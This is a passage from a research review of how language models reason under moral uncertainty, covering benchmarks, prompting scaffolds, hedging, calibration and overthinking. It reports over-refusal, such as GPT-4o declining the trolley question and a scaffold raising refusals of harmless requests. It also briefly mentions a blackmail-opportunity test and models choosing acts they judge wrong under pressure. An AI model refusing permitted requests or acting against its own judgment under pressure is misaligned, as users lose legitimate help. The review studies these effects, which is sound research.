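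A separate part of *MoReBench* measured how well models reason within an assigned theory, using 30 scenarios for each of five theories. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for act utilitarianism, 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for Gauthier's contractarianism. Scores varied far more between individual models. On virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and a large Qwen3 model scored 74.7%. Each theory had its own scoring criteria, so some of the difference between theories may come from stricter marking.

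If the difference is real, it affects all three procedures. "My favorite theory" would work better for a model that favors Kant than for one that favors Gauthier. Expected choiceworthiness would add up well-founded and poorly founded scores as though they were equally reliable, and some delegates in a parliament would argue their theory's case badly. The experts' perspective is also limited, since most of them came from Western countries, as Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) note in a summary of the benchmark.

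### Does naming the theory help?

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of moral theories without asking for verdicts. Its benchmark takes arguments about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A model gets the premises and has to supply the conclusion, or the reverse. It also gets one of four levels of help: the relevant paragraph without the theory's name, the paragraph with the name, the paragraph with definitions of key concepts, or the whole article.

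Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the right claims and penalizes adding wrong ones. Providing the theory's name, the definitions or the full article barely helped. The name may have added little because a paragraph about the ethics of using people as means already makes clear which theory is at issue. In a follow-up with newer models, removing the paragraph hardly hurt scores and often improved them, which suggests that the models already knew these standard arguments.

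Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Adding a short explanation of what counts as an argument also raised most models' scores. The original scores therefore partly measured whether a model guessed the expected format. A single model generated all the reference arguments, and no human experts took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

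The results from Kierans and colleagues, like the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, suggest that a scaffold probably doesn't need to introduce the model to deontology. The model may benefit more from an exact description of the output, such as one score for each option under each theory. But Kierans and colleagues did not test whether models can apply a theory to an unfamiliar dilemma, which is much harder than reconstructing a published argument.

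### Whether agreement is the right test

Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgment with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger, so we would not call it good at mathematics. On this view, a model that predicts the majority label has learned something about people but has not necessarily learned ethics. Kierans and colleagues similarly distinguish sharing people's values from being able to apply a moral principle.

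The objection is especially strong for moral uncertainty, because the procedures exist partly to take minority views seriously. Suppose someone has 80% credence in a view that eating meat is fine, which scores it at +1, and 20% credence in a view that it is seriously wrong, which scores it at −10. Both views score not eating it at 0. Expected choiceworthiness gives eating meat 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and recommends against it, while "my favorite theory" recommends eating it. In a society where most people eat meat without qualms, a test based on majority labels would mark expected choiceworthiness wrong and "my favorite theory" right, so majority opinion would decide the philosophical dispute over whether stakes should count.

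Using philosophers instead of the public runs into the same problem, because philosophers are divided almost evenly among the main families of moral theory, and *MoReBench*'s experts could argue well for either side of a case. The choice of people also matters. The Moral Dilemma Dataset reflects the views of an English-speaking internet forum, and Machidon and colleagues' five annotators shared a Central European background.

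The spread of opinion seems a fairer target, since matching it doesn't require treating the minority as mistaken. *Who Gets the Kidney?* defends this target because one deployed system may answer the same question many times, so its pattern of answers should resemble society's. This is surely right for describing public opinion, but much less attractive for allocating kidneys. If a model gave the kidney to the younger of two patients 60% of the time because 60% of people would, patients in identical positions would be treated differently for no reason that applied to them.

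Defenders of agreement can reply that some cases are clear enough to constrain any acceptable procedure. If a scaffold leads a model to conclude that it is fine to torture a stranger for fun, we should reject the scaffold, not revise our view of torture. Philosophers argue similarly when they reject a rule because it can require an act that someone is 90% sure is wrong, or because it lets a theory with 1% of the credence determine every verdict. Large majorities have been badly wrong before, as they were about slavery, so the constraint can't be absolute. But we would have very little reason to trust a procedure whose verdicts contradicted nearly everyone's on nearly every easy case.

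I find this reply convincing but limited, because the clearest cases don't reveal differences between the procedures. When every theory ranks the same option first, "my favorite theory" selects it, expected choiceworthiness selects it as long as the credences stay fixed, and the delegates vote for it unanimously. A wrong verdict in such a case shows that the model scored the options badly or did not follow the instructions.

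Cases where the theories conflict but most people agree are more useful. In the surgeon case, a simple utilitarian calculation favors cutting up one healthy patient to save five, and most people are appalled. Suppose a model has 0.60 credence in utilitarianism, 0.25 in deontology and 0.15 in contractualism. The theories score the operation at +4, −10 and −5 respectively, and all score leaving the patient alone at 0. "My favorite theory" and a simple vote both endorse the operation. Expected choiceworthiness rejects it, because its expected score is 2.4 − 2.5 − 0.75 = −0.85. If deontology and contractualism scored it at −5 and −2 instead, the expected score would be +0.85, and all three procedures would endorse it.

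Public revulsion at the operation therefore counts against particular combinations of procedure, credences and scores, and any of the three could be at fault. To tell which, a researcher needs a record of the credences and scores as well as the verdict. The researcher can then change the credences and scores one at a time and see which change brings the verdict back into line with public opinion.

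## Hedging, refusal and stated uncertainty

A model can agree with the public about whether to pull the lever and still mislead a user about how doubtful the case is. All three procedures start from doubt but end in a choice, so they need not make a model more hesitant. Researchers don't appear to have counted hedges under any of the three, though they have done so under ordinary prompts and under a prompt that explicitly asks for doubts. Those counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a hedge.

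### One response, several categories

Suppose a user asks a model whether to pull the lever in a trolley problem. In a *refusal*, the model declines to answer. In a *non-committal answer*, it discusses the case but doesn't choose, perhaps because the choice depends on one's moral theory. In a *verdict with stated doubts*, it recommends pulling the lever but adds that the duty not to kill may matter more than the model has assumed.

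*Spread*, the degree to which verdicts differ over repeated samples, is separate from hedging. A model that answers "pull" in 60 runs and "leave it" in 40 has a lot of spread, even if it never hedges. If it recommends pulling every time, it has no spread, even when every answer includes the same three caveats.

Where a study draws the lines between hedging, refusal and stated uncertainty can affect its results more than the model's behavior does. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeats an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gave far more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. The prompt contained the name of the trolley problem but no description of it, the question "Should I pull the lever?", and an instruction to answer yes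 or no and give the number of deaths.

Many of GPT-4o's 1,000 responses began with an apology for not giving a simple answer, explained who would die in each case, and ended by saying that the choice depended on one's ethical perspective. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl's coding rule, which Himmelreich tried to match, counts such a response as engaging with the question without giving a clear answer. A stricter rule counts any response that contains refusal wording as a refusal.

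| GPT-4o's responses | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, pull | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| No | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| No clear answer | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Refusal | 13.7% | 43.6% |

The stricter rule counts 436 responses as refusals, and the original rule puts 299 of them under "no clear answer". A study that searched for expressions of doubt might count these 299 as stated uncertainty, and a study of spread would have to drop them or give them a middle value.

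How we count non-answers also affects how utilitarian the model looks. GPT-4o favored pulling in 30% of all its responses, but in 59% of those with a clear answer (303 of 510). If each non-answer counts as half a yes, the figure is 55%.

Automatic coding adds its own errors. The model o3 writes curly apostrophes, so a program that searches for "can't" with a straight apostrophe will miss some of its refusals. Himmelreich's program corrected the apostrophes in 134 responses.

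### Refusals that depend on the wording

In a second round, with 100 responses per wording, GPT-4o gave no clear answer to the original question 69% of the time. When the prompt included a full description of the case, every response chose pulling. When the question was whether pulling was "morally permissible", 99% of responses were yes.

Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered the refusals and that the refusals don't express a moral judgment. He seems right that they don't express a moral judgment, but the request for advice can't be the whole cause, because the full description of the problem also ended with "Should I pull the lever?" Some of GPT-4o's responses included a question about which version of the problem the user meant, which suggests that leaving out the description contributed to the refusals.

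Removing non-answers does not reveal a single underlying verdict. When asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o avoided an answer in only 3% of its responses and said no in 59%.

Refusal rates were just as unstable in the footbridge case. o3-mini refused 86% of the time when the prompt requested "Yes or No" and 52% when it requested "No or Yes", but it never refused when the prompt described the case. GPT-4o's share of non-answers to the trolley question rose from 49% to 69% in nine days, with the same prompt and model version. A researcher who tested a plain question one week and a moral parliament the next could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the parliament.

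### How often models and people hesitate

*Who Gets the Kidney?* provides the best baseline, because it gave people and models the same way to express indecision. Each could choose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, or answer "flip a coin". People chose the coin in a wide range of cases, but the 2024 and 2025 models tested hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still much less often than people. The models remained decisive when the researchers replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

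The study also found that, without the coin, 17.3% of people's choices went to the less often chosen patient, compared with 0.2 to 6.2% of individual models' choices. This comparison is less informative about doubt because it compares disagreement among many people with variation within one model. A person who answered the same question 60 times might vary as little as a model does.

Choosing the coin isn't a perfect measure of doubt either, because someone may be sure that two similar patients have equal claims and that a lottery is the fair way to choose between them.

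Some of the models' decisiveness may come from the format, which let each model see its earlier answers. When the researchers removed that history, three models chose the coin slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro then chose it every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. Raising the temperature to 2, which makes outputs much more random, led GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose the coin almost always, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so a high rate of indecision is not enough to show good judgment.

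Training also failed to teach models when people hesitate. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin instead of picking a patient. None of the models had chosen the coin before training, and afterwards they chose it often. But more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because people differ and the models didn't know whose decision they were predicting.

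Newer models also seem more decisive than older ones. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found high uncertainty in most models' answers to ambiguous scenarios, although most OpenAI and Anthropic models were already confident. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on 302 of those scenarios, with 60 samples per scenario. For 19 models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule at stake was below one half, and most developers' newer releases tended to fall below one quarter.

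This result about spread could mean that newer models have firmer moral preferences, or just that they are less prone to picking whichever option comes first, a habit that also produces a score of one half. The experiment forced a choice and turned reasoning off, which left the models little room to state doubts, so it doesn't show that current chatbots express less doubt in ordinary conversation.

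### A prompt with a section for doubts

Cooper and Velásquez tested whether a scaffold can make models state more uncertainty. Their narration-of-thought prompt has the model write five sections in the first person:

1. who the decision-maker is and what they know
2. who else has a stake in the decision
3. what each option would lead to, at least two steps ahead
4. what remains uncertain about those outcomes
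5. the decision and the reasons for it

They tested this prompt on GPT-5.4-nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 100 scenarios from *DailyDilemmas*, with 5 or 20 answers sampled per scenario. The main comparison was with a prompt containing only the instruction to think step by step and then answer. Another language model counted the stakeholders and stated uncertainties in each answer.

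Depending on the model, 50 to 72% of answers stated no uncertainty under the step-by-step prompt, compared with 1 to 24% under the five-section prompt. The share of answers that named at most one stakeholder fell from 15–31% to about 1% or less. In one scenario, a crucial member of a project team falls seriously ill and the manager has to decide whether to compromise on quality. GPT-5.4-nano's step-by-step answer mentioned only the sick colleague and stated no uncertainty, while its five-section answer named six parties and warned that its projections were only scenarios.

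The biggest drop, 72 points for GPT-5.4-nano, had an unstable baseline. Cooper and Velásquez reran the step-by-step prompt on the model one day after the main experiment, using 30 scenarios, and this time every answer they checked stated some uncertainty. They suspect the model was updated in the meantime.

### Did the five sections matter?

Longer answers have more room for doubts, so Cooper and Velásquez added a control with a similar token limit. In it, they told the model to think in detail, explore every relevant perspective and articulate uncertainty before committing. The last two columns of the table report Cliff's delta for the number of stated uncertainties. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the five-section answer has more stated uncertainties than the other answer, minus the share in which it has fewer.

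| Model | Drop in answers without uncertainty | Answers without uncertainty under the control | Delta against the control | Delta against step-by-step, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72 points | 14% | +0.93 | +0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44 points | 0% | −0.44 | +0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 points | 4% | +0.65 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 points | 0% | +0.13 | −0.03 |

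On both Claude models, the control eliminated more of the answers that stated no uncertainty than the five-section prompt did, which still left 20 to 25% of them. The same must be true of Grok, because at least half of its step-by-step answers stated no uncertainty, so the five-section prompt's 44-point drop leaves at least about 6%.

Cooper and Velásquez put more weight on the number of uncertainties. They write that the five-section prompt kept an advantage of +0.65 to +0.93 on three of the four models, but their table shows an advantage that large on only two. On Haiku the advantage was slight, and on Grok the control produced more uncertainties.

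The control prompt also included a request for uncertainty, so the control can't isolate the effect of length. Isolating it would require an equally long answer to a prompt that doesn't mention uncertainty.

The statistical adjustment for length is more informative. It removes the effect on the two Claude models, which stated doubts about as often per unit of length under both prompts but gave five-section answers that were several times longer. A user would still see more doubts in the longer answers, but the increase appears to come from their length. This suggests that a parliament or a table of scores could raise the number of stated doubts on some models just by making them write more.

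Cooper and Velásquez also tested Sonnet on 30 scenarios, removing one section at a time. Without the uncertainty section, the number of stated uncertainties fell (delta −0.92). Removing any other section changed it by 0.02 at most. The instruction to state uncertainties accounts for nearly all of them, and the narrative around it seems to add nothing.

The delta of −0.92 is hard to reconcile with the main result. An answer that states no uncertainties can't state more of them than another answer, so if 20% of the full prompt's answers stated none, the delta's magnitude could be at most 0.80. The 30 scenarios may have been unusual, or the judge may have coded the answers differently.

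This possibility is more serious because the judges were models. The two main judges, Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano, gave the same uncertainty score to only 41% of answers. Their weighted agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Grok, a third judge used on a smaller sample, ranked the prompts in the same order but found a much smaller difference, with an average of 2.18 stated uncertainties in step-by-step answers and 2.93 in five-section answers. No human raters checked any of these counts.

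### Compliance is not calibration

The prompt includes an instruction to state uncertainties, so finding them shows that the model followed it. Cooper and Velásquez had a model rewrite the step-by-step prompt into a much simpler one that still called for uncertainty but had no required sections and set a 450-word limit. GPT-5.4-nano stated an average of 2.83 uncertainties with the simpler prompt, compared with 2.97 with the original five-section prompt, and used less than half as many tokens. Another rewritten prompt required at least one uncertainty for every party involved, so a developer could presumably get almost any number by changing the instruction.

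Cooper and Velásquez didn't collect human answers or ask experts how much doubt each case warranted, so the study doesn't indicate how many doubts would be appropriate. They also used only dilemmas, so the results can't show whether the prompt would produce as many doubts about a clear-cut case, such as whether to torture a stranger for fun.

The doubts are also mostly about facts rather than moral principles. The fourth section asks what remains unknown about the *consequences* of each option, so a model could fill it with questions about whether a friend will discover a lie without addressing whether honesty matters more than kindness.

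Cooper and Velásquez report that the five-section prompt made decisions less varied over repeated samples, though the answers contained more stated doubts. On 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones, GPT-5.4-nano's refusal rate rose from 13.6% to 23.6%. The other three models showed no significant change.

In another test, a model had the opportunity to blackmail someone. All 12 five-section answers reasoned against the blackmail, but they hit the token limit before the model had formally declined, so the researchers' software recorded them as hedges instead of refusals. A moral parliament with many speeches could easily have the same problem.

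### Adding randomness instead of doubts

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, changed the models' computations without changing the prompt. They gave 32 open models driverless-car dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine and measured the probability of answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". They then applied dropout, which randomly disables some of the connections that determine how much each word influences the others.

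At a dropout rate of 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people's preferences, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. The distance between each model and the human visitors covers nine features, such as age and social status, and 0 is a perfect match. The best result came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose distance fell from 0.686 to 0.522.

Dropout also raised entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when it is evenly split between two. Kwon and colleagues divide total entropy into conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about individual dilemmas, and mutual information, which measures how much the probabilities differ from one dilemma to another. Nearly all of the increase came from mutual information.

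Suppose a model picks "Case 1" with probability 0.9 in every dilemma. Its total entropy is about 0.47, all of it conditional. If the probability is instead 0.9 in half of the dilemmas and 0.1 in the other half, total entropy rises to 1 because the model no longer favors one label overall. Conditional entropy stays at about 0.47 because the model's confidence in each dilemma is unchanged.

Kwon and colleagues describe their method as reducing the models' confidence, but their figures are at least as consistent with random noise diluting preferences that were more extreme than people's. For example, if a model spares the young 95% of the time and people do so 75% of the time, reversing one in ten of the model's choices at random lowers its rate to 86%, which is closer to people's, without improving its judgment. Dropout may also have weakened a bias towards one label, which Oh and Demberg found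 can distort this kind of test.

Dropout wouldn't help a user see that a case is difficult, because each answer can still pick one option without expressing doubt. It could help in a system that samples many answers and reports how they split.

### Advisers that keep the question open

An adviser might also try to change how uncertain the *user* is. *Staying with the Uncertainty* (2026) tested three conversational strategies meant to help people live with an unresolved dilemma: adding perspectives, preserving the tension between them, and reflecting on the process. The controls were an ordinary adviser, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. Another language model played a user with an assigned persona and completed questionnaires before and after the conversation.

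All six kinds of adviser produced distinguishable conversations. The uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained but not in how much the simulated users revised their positions, so counting changed minds would miss the difference. Using simulated users is a limitation because real people may react differently. Someone who wants to know whether to report a colleague, for example, might find the adviser's third open question valuable or infuriating.

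The study also found that simulated users could match the ambiguity in human responses in two ways. With open models, different personas took different sides, while with closed models, each persona hedged. A questionnaire average could look the same in both cases, even though committed people who disagree are very different from people who can't decide.

### Predictions for the three procedures

The effects of the three procedures on hedging are untested, but some predictions follow from how the procedures work. The lever case can serve as an example, assuming that the model follows the instructions and that the original credences and scores stay fixed.

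| Procedure | Verdict in one answer | Verdicts over 100 runs | Doubt the model could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| My favorite theory | Leave | 100 leave | 55% credence in theories that disagree |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Pull | 100 pull | Margin of 0.7 |
| Parliament, most votes wins | Pull | 100 pull | Vote of 55 to 45 |
| Parliament, proportional chances | Pull or leave | About 55 pull, 45 leave | Vote of 55 to 45 |

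The "my favorite theory" procedure probably hides the most doubt. Once the model has picked deontology, it reasons as though deontology were true and leaves the other theories out of its answer, even when together they hold most of its credence. It may still express doubt about how a duty applies, but not about whether duties should decide the matter. The simplest remedy is to report the credences next to the verdict.

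Expected choiceworthiness gives a margin between the options, but the lever case's margin of 0.7 means little by itself, because doubling every score would double it. One option is to divide the margin by the total size of the theories' contributions. This gives 0.7 / (0.9 + 1.4 + 0.2) = 0.28, on a scale where 0 is a tie and 1 means that every theory with a preference agrees. If deontology scores pulling the lever at −4 instead of −2, the result is −0.2 / 3.4, or about −0.06. The verdict changes to leaving the lever alone, and a user ought to know how narrow it is. This ratio still depends on putting the theories on a common scale.

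The margin also isn't the probability that the verdict is right. Theories with 55% of the credence favor pulling in both versions of the case. In the chimpanzee example, Susan's compromise can win by a wide margin even though she is certain it is slightly wrong. A good report would therefore include both the margin and the credence on each side.

A parliament's vote share is easier to understand, but bargaining can hide the disagreement behind it. If the delegates unite behind a compromise, as the stakeholder agents in Cooper and Velásquez's other experiment did, the final vote may be unanimous even though the theories still disagree about the original options. A vote taken before the debate would record that disagreement. Under proportional chances voting, the doubt appears only as variation across repeated answers, so someone who asks once gets a firm answer with no sign that the next user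 may get the opposite one.

A multi-theory prompt should produce the most non-committal answers, because it omits the step of choosing between the theories' conclusions. An experimenter could easily test this with two of the 37 grounds that Lee and colleagues list. Under one, the model compares the conclusions of several frameworks without reducing them to a single metric. Under the other, it assigns credibility to the theories and chooses the most probable answer. The experimenter could assign one or the other and count how often the model fails to choose. The output format would have to allow hedging, because a program that reads only "pull" or "leave" from the last line can't record it.

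The procedures also help determine how much doubt a model should express, because each produces a number that can be compared with the model's wording. In the lever case, the two options tie under expected choiceworthiness when pulling the lever scores about −3.6 under deontology. An experimenter could give the model deontology scores from 0 to −10 and have people rate how hesitant each answer sounds, without showing them the scores. The answers should sound most hesitant near −3.6 and more confident towards either end. If the model attaches the same three caveats at every score, the user can't tell from them how close the decision was.

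## Cases where a scaffold makes answers worse

Adding the same caveats to every answer is unhelpful, but it doesn't change the verdict. Some scaffolds also turn good verdicts into bad ones. Nobody appears to have looked for such failures in a full version of any of the three procedures, so the evidence comes from other multi-step prompts.

A scaffold can make answers worse in at least four ways. It can cause more errors on clear cases, such as condemning a parent for telling a crying baby that she is loved. It can also harm *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of ten verdicts stated with 90% confidence, about nine should be correct. When the correct answer is "ambiguous", a scaffold may push the model into a yes or a no. Finally, the verdict may no longer follow from the reasoning, as when a model calculates a total of −0.2 for pulling the lever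 and recommends pulling it anyway. A study that records only accuracy will miss poor calibration and mismatches between reasoning and verdict, and most datasets can't show whether a model was pushed into a yes or a no because they don't allow "ambiguous" as an answer.

### Long prompts on easy questions

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven prompting strategies on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model, though its tables include only ten of the strategies. The shortest prompt contained only the question and the answer format. Others added five worked examples or had the model plan its approach before answering ("plan-and-solve"). The strategy closest to a multi-theory prompt had the model judge the case by Schwartz's ten basic values, then by care ethics, and then combine the two. This pair had performed best in the experiment by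 Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens.

The longest prompt was a five-step thought experiment. In separate turns, the model asked questions about issues like intent, harm and consent, answered them, wrote three summaries of what was at stake, chose the best summary, and gave a verdict based on it. This took more than 12,000 tokens per ETHICS item, compared with 127 to 264 for the question alone.

The table shows results averaged across the four models. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers made small edits to ETHICS items.

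| Prompt | ETHICS | *Scruples* | After small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 92.2% | 47.3% | −4.5 |
| Five examples | 93.1% | 54.2% | −4.5 |
| Five examples with reasons | 92.7% | 58.9% | −5.8 |
| Plan-and-solve | 92.3% | 52.4% | −4.6 |
| First principles | 90.3% | 54.6% | −4.4 |
| Values, then care ethics | 88.3% | 52.7% | −6.4 |
| Answer, critique, revise | 78.8% | 41.7% | −7.2 |
| Five-step thought experiment | 82.3% | 28.9% | −11.4 |

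On ETHICS, the short prompts and the examples beat the long procedures. Calibration followed a similar pattern. Thomas and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence, measured the gap in each bin between confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. For GPT-4.1, this calibration error was 0.117 under the thought experiment and 0.031 under plan-and-solve. But the values prompt, which used less than a tenth as many tokens as the thought experiment, scored 0.116, so length can't fully explain the error.

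Small samples seriously weaken this comparison. The thought-experiment prompt ran on only 100 ETHICS items per model (50 for Claude), while the question-only prompt ran on up to 1,700. Each result comes from a single run without error bars. With 100 items, chance could easily explain GPT-4.1's drop from 94.6% to 90.0%, but not Gemini's drop from 92.6% to 72.4%.

Small samples also inflate calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, its accuracy will differ from 90% by about seven points on average, compared with about four points for 40 answers. Part of GPT-4.1's gap may come from comparing 100 items with 400. But the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in confidence without using bins, also rose from 0.031 to 0.092, so the deterioration is probably real.

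The prompts with examples had an advantage too, because Thomas and colleagues took the examples from the same datasets as the test items. The examples may have taught the models how these annotators judge cases rather than how to reason about morality.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that as a model's own text accumulates during long reasoning, the model loses track of the original question. Their accuracy and F1 figures also imply that, if half of Gemini's test items described unacceptable behavior, about four in five of its errors under the thought experiment condemned acceptable behavior. A prompt that asks about harm, consent and neglected obligations may lead a model to find fault where there is none. This is hard to check because the template printed in the paper asks whether to fulfill a user's request, so the wording for moral scenarios must have been different.

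### The same scaffold on harder cases

The first-principles prompt mostly helped on *Scruples*, whose stories are longer and more disputed. The prompt, which has the model list the facts, relate them to a value and deduce a conclusion, raised accuracy from 54.6% to 63.0% for Claude, from 49.3% to 59.0% for DeepSeek and from 34.8% to 49.3% for Gemini, but lowered it from 50.3% to 47.0% for GPT-4.1.

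The values prompt lowered all four models' accuracy on the clear cases in ETHICS and raised it on the disputed cases in *Scruples*. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone designing a moral-uncertainty scaffold, because someone who tested the prompt only on clear cases would have rejected it.

Random noise would produce some of the contrast between clear and disputed cases. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a scaffold reverses a random tenth of its verdicts. Accuracy falls to 86%, because nearly every reversal replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the model started at 50% accuracy, the same reversals would not change its accuracy on average. A scaffold that changes verdicts somewhat at random will therefore lower accuracy on clear cases but can look harmless on disputed ones.

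The thought experiment did badly on both datasets. On *Scruples*, long deliberation did not make GPT-4.1 more accurate or suitably uncertain. The model matched the label only 27.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.656, which is consistent with average confidence of about 93% and wrong answers on nearly three stories in four.

### Small edits to a scenario

For the last column of the table, Thomas and colleagues wrote ETHICS-Contrast, a set of 200 pairs in which they changed an ETHICS item slightly, for instance by adding a negation or swapping who did what. Half of the edits should reverse the verdict, which tests responsiveness, and half should leave it unchanged, which tests invariance. The published scores appear to pool the two.

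GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the original items correctly both with the thought experiment and with the question alone. On the edited items, its accuracy fell to 86% with the thought experiment and 94.5% with the question alone. But the thought experiment covered only about 50 pairs, so its 12-point drop amounts to six items. Gemini and DeepSeek showed similar drops on equally small samples, which makes the pattern more convincing than any one figure.

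Accuracy improved from the original items to the edited ones only when Claude criticized and revised its own answers, rising from 65.3% to 74.0%. This improvement is misleading because accuracy with this scaffold was so low on the originals that it had little room to fall. The 74.0% is still far below the 91.0% Claude reached on the edited items with the question alone.

Three of the researchers both wrote and checked the edits, and accuracy fell on the edited items with almost every prompt. Those items may be harder or their labels less reliable, so the better evidence of harm is that accuracy fell more with the thought experiment than with the short prompts.

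### A right answer lost in a long chain

*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of overthinking. The benchmark tests models that take images as well as text, using pictures of everyday scenes with speech bubbles. In one, a man on a train announces that he will take the seat next to a woman. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered that this wasn't morally wrong. The version trained to reason before answering first found no clear immoral act, then raised the possibility of unwanted attention, noted that taking a seat is normal, returned to the idea of disrespect, and finally judged the man's action wrong.

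Yan and colleagues compared three models with their reasoning versions on three tasks: judging whether a behavior is wrong, identifying the moral foundation it violates (such as fairness or loyalty), and choosing what to say in the speaker's place.

| Accuracy without → with reasoning | Judging | Identifying the foundation | Choosing what to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 69.3% → 65.4% | 55.3% → 63.3% | 63.9% → 57.0% |
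| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.7% → 69.4% | 50.8% → 58.9% | 54.8% → 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.2% → 66.3% | 59.3% → 63.2% | 66.0% → 65.8% |

Reasoning lowered the average score across tasks for only one model, GLM, from 62.8% to 61.9%. It helped all three models identify the moral foundation but made two of them worse at judging. A scaffold could likewise improve a model's account of the values at stake while making its verdict worse.

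For every model and task, reasoning was also longer in incorrect answers than in correct ones, by 39% when Qwen judged whether behavior was wrong. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a difficult picture can lead to both longer reasoning and a mistake. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by stopping a model's reasoning at several points on the same picture and asking for a verdict each time.

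These models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and newer models may be less vulnerable. In Madur's comparison, switching on reasoning changed only 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that change, so overthinking could have lowered their accuracy on those scenarios by at most one percentage point. However, Madur used light reasoning settings, and the scenarios had no correct labels.

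Moral deliberation can also help. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that judge an act to be wrong and then choose it under pressure. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards their own judgment. It did so more than a non-moral task of the same length, a control that most studies of moral prompts lack. Llama-3.1 made wrongful choices about 30% as often after deliberation as after the non-moral task. The proportional reduction was almost the same without the pressure.

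On the other model, OLMo-3, only 8% of the reasoning chains finished within the 512-token limit, so most of its choices came after reasoning that had been cut off. We therefore can't infer from the benefit there what would happen if the model finished reasoning. Also, the standard of comparison was each model's own judgment, which may be wrong.

### Theories selected and then ignored

A model can also follow a scaffold's steps without using the results. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, selecting theoretical grounds before answering helped Qwen3-4B slightly but lowered the average scores of Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to models ignoring the grounds they selected, which leaves their reasoning shallow and one-sided.

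Annotators checked how many of the selected grounds Qwen3-4B used in 20 answers in each of three languages. The model used 52% of them in English, 42% in Hindi and 32% in Chinese.

Lee and colleagues then trained each model on its own successful reasoning. They generated dilemmas about characters whose values determine the correct answer, had each model select grounds and reason from them, and kept only the correct answers. After this training, the two-step procedure beat untrained direct answering by 4.23 points for Qwen3-4B, 3.02 for Qwen3-8B and 0.63 for Gemma3-4B.

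It is less clear that the training worked by making the models use their grounds. On MCLASH, a version of *CLASH* in six languages, Qwen3-4B scored 58.81 before training when it answered directly. The trained model scored 61.37 without grounds in the prompt and 62.80 with them, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't require them. Qwen3-4B's use of the selected grounds also rose by only 5 to 10 points, depending on the language.

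Checking the answers mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same mix of yes, no and ambiguous answers, but without a way to tell which were right, its average score on MCLASH didn't improve.

A model can also use more grounds without weighing them against each other. In one dilemma, a doctor considers telling patients which political candidate would serve them best, and the character judging him values both informed patients and professional boundaries. The untrained model used three of its ten grounds and answered yes. The trained model used eight, but it gave most of them a quick, separate verdict and never compared them. It concluded yes in its private reasoning, then gave "ambiguous" as its final answer. If "ambiguous" was correct, as the character's two values suggest, the answer would count as a success on the dataset even though the model had reached a different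 conclusion in its reasoning. A model using an expected-choiceworthiness table could fail in the same way, by filling in every cell and then giving a verdict that isn't based on the total.

Moral-uncertainty grounds lowered scores in Korean and Chinese. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Confucian ethics, but they translated the prompts with Google Translate, so awkward wording is another possible explanation. The English results include a gain for one of these grounds, "Probabilistic Moral Uncertainty", which tells the model to assign credibility to theories and choose the most probable answer. In cases where the model had selected it, having grounds in the prompt raised the trained model's score by 9.6 points, the largest gain for any ground in English. However, the comparison appears to remove all the selected grounds at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this one. With 37 grounds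 and six languages, some large gains would also turn up by chance.

### Losing a correct "ambiguous"

On MCLASH, selecting grounds without extra training made models answer "ambiguous" less often in cases where that was the correct answer, although consulting several theories might be expected to make them give it more often. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six languages.

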